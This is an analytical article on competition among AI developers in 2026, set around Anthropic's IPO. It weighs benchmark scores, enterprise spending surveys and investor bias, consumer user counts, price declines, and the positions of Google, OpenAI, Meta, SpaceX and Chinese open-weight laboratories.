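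The gap between the leaders and cheaper developers also supports his view. Moonshot has far less capital than the big American companies, and its model Kimi is 19 points behind Fable. Artificial Analysis classes Kimi as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained network, although Moonshot had not yet released it when Artificial Analysis scored it in October. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on Artificial Analysis' old tests and by 12 on its new ones, which are mostly private. Developers of open models may have tuned them to the public tests, or the new tests may be better at separating strong models from very strong ones. Either way, the older scores made the cheaper developers look closer to the leaders than they were.

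Meta shows that more cash doesn't always produce a better model. It expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects this year, mostly AI infrastructure, yet Muse Wonder scores slightly below Moonshot's Kimi. Some of that infrastructure serves Meta's advertising and apps, and Muse Wonder Full may do better, but if quality rose in proportion to cash, Meta would be far ahead of Moonshot.

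Google also had plenty of money all year, but before Argon, its best model above the small, fast Flash class scored 30 on the old index, 23 points below Argon. Money didn't keep Google at the front, though it probably helped it return. OpenAI and Anthropic are a closer comparison. In the third quarter, OpenAI's costs were $20.9 billion even without share-based pay, while Anthropic's total operating costs were about $17.5 billion, yet Anthropic had the higher-scoring model on one of the two rankings in November.

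"Linearly" is also wrong because equal improvements in how well a model predicts text generally require a developer to multiply its compute, so each one costs more than the last. Running costs follow a similar pattern. Fable scores four points higher than Neon on the Intelligence Index but costs about four times as much per task, at $26.54 compared with $6.44.

Any lead that money buys also loses its value quickly. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol model matches the score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows a similar fall in prices on its service, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. Between January and late November, paid usage rose 52-fold and spending rose 8.4-fold, so the average price fell by 84%. This overstates the price cuts on individual models, because customers also switched to cheaper ones and reused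 more stored text, which costs less to process.

A developer therefore has to spend again every few months to keep its lead, and a steady income is more useful for that than one large share sale. Anthropic's IPO and private placement together raised $107 billion. Menlo estimates that the industry spends roughly that much on developing models in a year. OpenAI had more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason if it falls behind in 2027.

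### Anthropic's lead among businesses

Pejic's main evidence for Anthropic's lead is Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on API access to language models, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. These figures are a weak basis for leaving OpenAI out of the race, since its share is more than three times Google's.

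The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for Menlo between 8 and 26 September. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), they control more than $4 billion of AI spending, about 2% of Menlo's estimate of the market.

A handful of companies could swing a result like this. SaaStr reports that the average company spent 2.5 times what it had planned on AI, while the median company spent 1.2 times, so a few heavy users account for much of the total. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) finds even greater concentration among customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, with 1% of these businesses responsible for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If Menlo's sample followed the same pattern, four of its 400 respondents would account for most of the money. Menlo surveyed larger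 companies, whose spending is probably less uneven, but 55% is still a much rougher estimate than a poll of that size would normally give.

Morning Consult's survey measured Google's business at a low point. The interviews ended four days before Google launched Argon, its first model above the Flash class in more than seven months.

API spending also leaves out subscriptions and AI features bundled with other software. Pejic makes this point about Google, which includes much of its AI in Google Workspace and Google Cloud. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 68% of companies running AI in production used Google Cloud or Gemini, compared with 41% for OpenAI. The 68% figure overstates the use of Google's models, since a company can run another developer's model on Google Cloud. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a July survey, found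 that Microsoft's Copilot was the most widely adopted product at large companies. Microsoft relies heavily on other developers' models, so Copilot's users can't all be attributed to a single developer.

Menlo also has a stake in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic. Its website congratulates the company on its IPO "from your partners at Menlo Ventures", and it published the survey 16 days before the listing. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which owns part of OpenAI, put OpenAI ahead. The firm polled 100 executives at very large companies and, according to The Decoder, found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models.

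Each investor therefore found that the company it had backed held slightly more than half the market. The a16z respondents were predicting their 2026 spending, so the survey probably dates from around the start of that year. Menlo's figure for OpenAI in 2025 was 27%, less than half of a16z's, so timing does not explain the disagreement. The two firms asked different companies about different kinds of spending. They do agree on the direction of change, since a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* also reports that Anthropic was gaining ground faster than any other leading developer.

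Pejic is right that Anthropic is well ahead. The companies' revenue is better evidence of this than either survey. Anthropic earned an estimated $13.6 billion from businesses in the third quarter, and OpenAI earned a little over $5 billion. OpenAI's figure would be about $8.6 billion if it counted cloud partners' sales as Anthropic does, assuming nearly all of those sales went to businesses. Using the higher figure, Anthropic's revenue from businesses was 1.6 times OpenAI's, close to the ratio of 1.8 in Menlo's survey.

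Counting customers instead of dollars makes the two companies look much closer.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on API access, September | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| US businesses on Ramp paying the company, October | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Companies naming it as their main platform for AI agents, August | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A company that buys one subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends millions. The index also misses large companies that manage their spending through other providers.

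The figures on AI agents come from *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026). They are the weakest of the three sets because the respondents volunteered and the leading company, which was Anthropic in June, changed almost every month as the sample changed.

Pejic also says Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is widening. It widened over the year to September, but more recent figures are mixed. In the week of 7 September, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Among Ramp's customers in October, token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, although Anthropic gained customers while OpenAI's customer count was flat.

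Anthropic took the lead among businesses long before it listed. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put it ahead of OpenAI on API spending in July 2025. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's count of customers in May 2026, by 41% to 39%.

These leads can change again, though not immediately. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey in which 47% of companies had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering. A new model at the top of the rankings will therefore win some customers within months, while others will keep a slightly worse model to avoid the work.

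### Google's reach and ChatGPT's lead

Pejic says ChatGPT still dominates among consumers but that its lead is shrinking dramatically. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in March, and Google's Gemini app had reached a billion users by October. These numbers are not directly comparable because Google has usually counted monthly users, which gives a higher total than counting weekly users. Gemini has become a rival on a similar scale, but ChatGPT could still have many more regular users.

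OpenAI is also earning more from consumers. The number of people paying for ChatGPT roughly doubled between March and early December, to more than 100 million. Claude's consumer business looks much smaller. Anthropic's subscriptions, including those sold to businesses, brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, while OpenAI earned around $5 billion from consumers in the third quarter alone.

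Google can use search and Android phones to put Gemini in front of people who never chose to download it. OpenAI has to attract its users and then pay to serve the large majority who use ChatGPT for free. If consumers come to see the two products as equally good, Google's position will be much stronger than OpenAI's. This is a reasonable prediction about the next few years, but it has little to do with Anthropic's listing.

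Google can also outspend the others. In the third quarter alone, Alphabet's capital spending was almost half of what Anthropic raised in its IPO and private placement together. Google now needs outside money for part of this spending, and by June it was planning to raise $80 billion, but unlike OpenAI, it has a large profit to show investors.

Pejic expects Google's own chips to strengthen the company further. They should lower its costs, but customers cannot yet see a clear benefit. Google cut token prices by 25% between Carbon and Neon. Yet when Artificial Analysis compared models on price and performance on 17 November, the day before it reviewed Neon, most of the models that no rival could beat on both were OpenAI's. Kan and colleagues found the same in their own tests after Neon came out. Google may be keeping the savings, or its models may need more computing to do the same work.

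Google profits if Anthropic wins the supposed race between them, because Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and sells it compute. Some of the money that investors gave Anthropic to compete with Google will therefore pay for Google's data centres.

### Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese laboratories

Pejic dismisses Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok because they lack influence in the market. Business spending supports his view of Llama, which receives only 7% of what American companies spend on open-weight models, itself a small market. But Meta can afford to keep trying.

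SpaceX is harder to dismiss. In October, 6.3% of the businesses on Ramp paid its AI division, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian, unlike Pejic, expects a three-way race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. At October's pace, SpaceX would need about 16 months to reach OpenAI's current share, and few companies sustain the growth of their fastest month for that long. But SpaceX has been listed since June and has a great deal of compute. If access to public investors matters as much as Pejic says, it should help SpaceX too.

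Neither company's models are far behind at everything. On a test of office work in late October, Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi all beat Google's Carbon, which then led the overall index. Kimi's score was 69 Elo points higher than Carbon's, which implies that graders would prefer Kimi's work about 60% of the time. Google's Neon has since passed all of them.

The Chinese laboratories compete mainly on price. In the week of 23 November, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, handled 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Large companies behave differently from OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly developers and can switch models easily. 岳 reports that open-weight models account for 19% of American companies' usage and 4% of their spending on models, and that Chinese developers receive 89% of the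 open-weight spending.

Their share of spending is low because their prices are low. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models, so a fifth of the usage earns about 4% of the revenue. Chinese developers therefore don't yet threaten Anthropic's place at the top, but they limit what every American developer can charge for simpler work. That hurts OpenAI most, because it has the largest losses to recover, but it also hurts Anthropic.

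### Capital, customers and capability

Pejic's claim is most plausible as a forecast about capital, since Google has its profits and Anthropic has its IPO money, while OpenAI still depends on private investors. But Meta and SpaceX also have public shareholders and large budgets, so at least four companies are well placed in a race for capital.

OpenAI is the only company near the top of both the business and consumer markets. Its main rival is Anthropic for business spending and Google for consumers.

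OpenAI is level with Anthropic or just behind it in capability, and Google is close to both on one ranking and well behind on the other. The listing changed none of this in its first two weeks, because the models were already out and customers had already chosen. The listing could matter later if OpenAI has to cut its spending on training. The first signs would be longer gaps between its model releases and a lower ranking, and neither had appeared by early December.
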